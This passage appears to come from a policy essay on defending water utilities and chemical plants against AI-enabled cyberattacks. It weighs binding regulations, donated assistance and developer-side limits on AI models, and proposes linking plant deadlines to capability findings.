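Kramer and colleagues want stronger defences at large water utilities and hands-on help for small ones, with federal support for both. A Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff would set tiered security standards for water utilities and provide $600 million a year. That is about $12,000 a year for each system if split evenly among some 50,000, or about $121,000 if split among only the 4,950 or so large and medium-sized ones. For a chemical plant, the cost of a binding deadline would depend heavily on the date. A plant can disconnect a controller from the internet without shutting down, but it usually has to shut down to replace one, and an extra shutdown can cost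 far more than the controller.

Opponents of binding rules can point out that governments write them slowly. The incident reporting rule was 13 months late by November 2026. At AISI's trend of a doubling every 4.7 months, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete would grow almost sevenfold in that time. A rule that prescribes particular products could be obsolete before anyone has to obey it. Rules about consequences would last longer because better AI would not make them out of date. For example, a regulator could require each company to show that it does not rely on programmable safeguards alone to prevent any accident that could kill people outside the plant. Companies could use their existing hazard studies to show this.

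Free help suits sites that could not meet a compliance deadline anyway. "Many rural providers simply don't have the resources they need," Texas Governor Greg Abbott said at the pilot's launch. The public cost is low because companies donate much of the work. Kramer and colleagues object that such projects do not address the underlying causes, and a utility without money or staff in August will probably still have neither in March, when the donated services may end. Public help can disappear just as quickly; CISA's chemical programme lost three-quarters of its staff in a year.

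Unlike either alternative, controls at the developers protect thousands of plants with a single change, including those that cannot alter anything until their next shutdown. Most of the burden falls on honest users, who have requests blocked and in June lost access to the model altogether. The serious objection is that the protection ends when open-weight models catch up, and a plant that has made no repairs by then gets no lasting benefit.

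Governments could link rules for plants to limits on AI models. When a developer or AISI finds that a withheld model can complete an attack on an industrial test range, regulators could give owners a fixed time, shorter than the expected lag, to disconnect exposed controllers and check their physical write protection, neither of which requires a shutdown. Regulators would need legal authority to set such a deadline, which they do not clearly have for most American chemical plants and water utilities.
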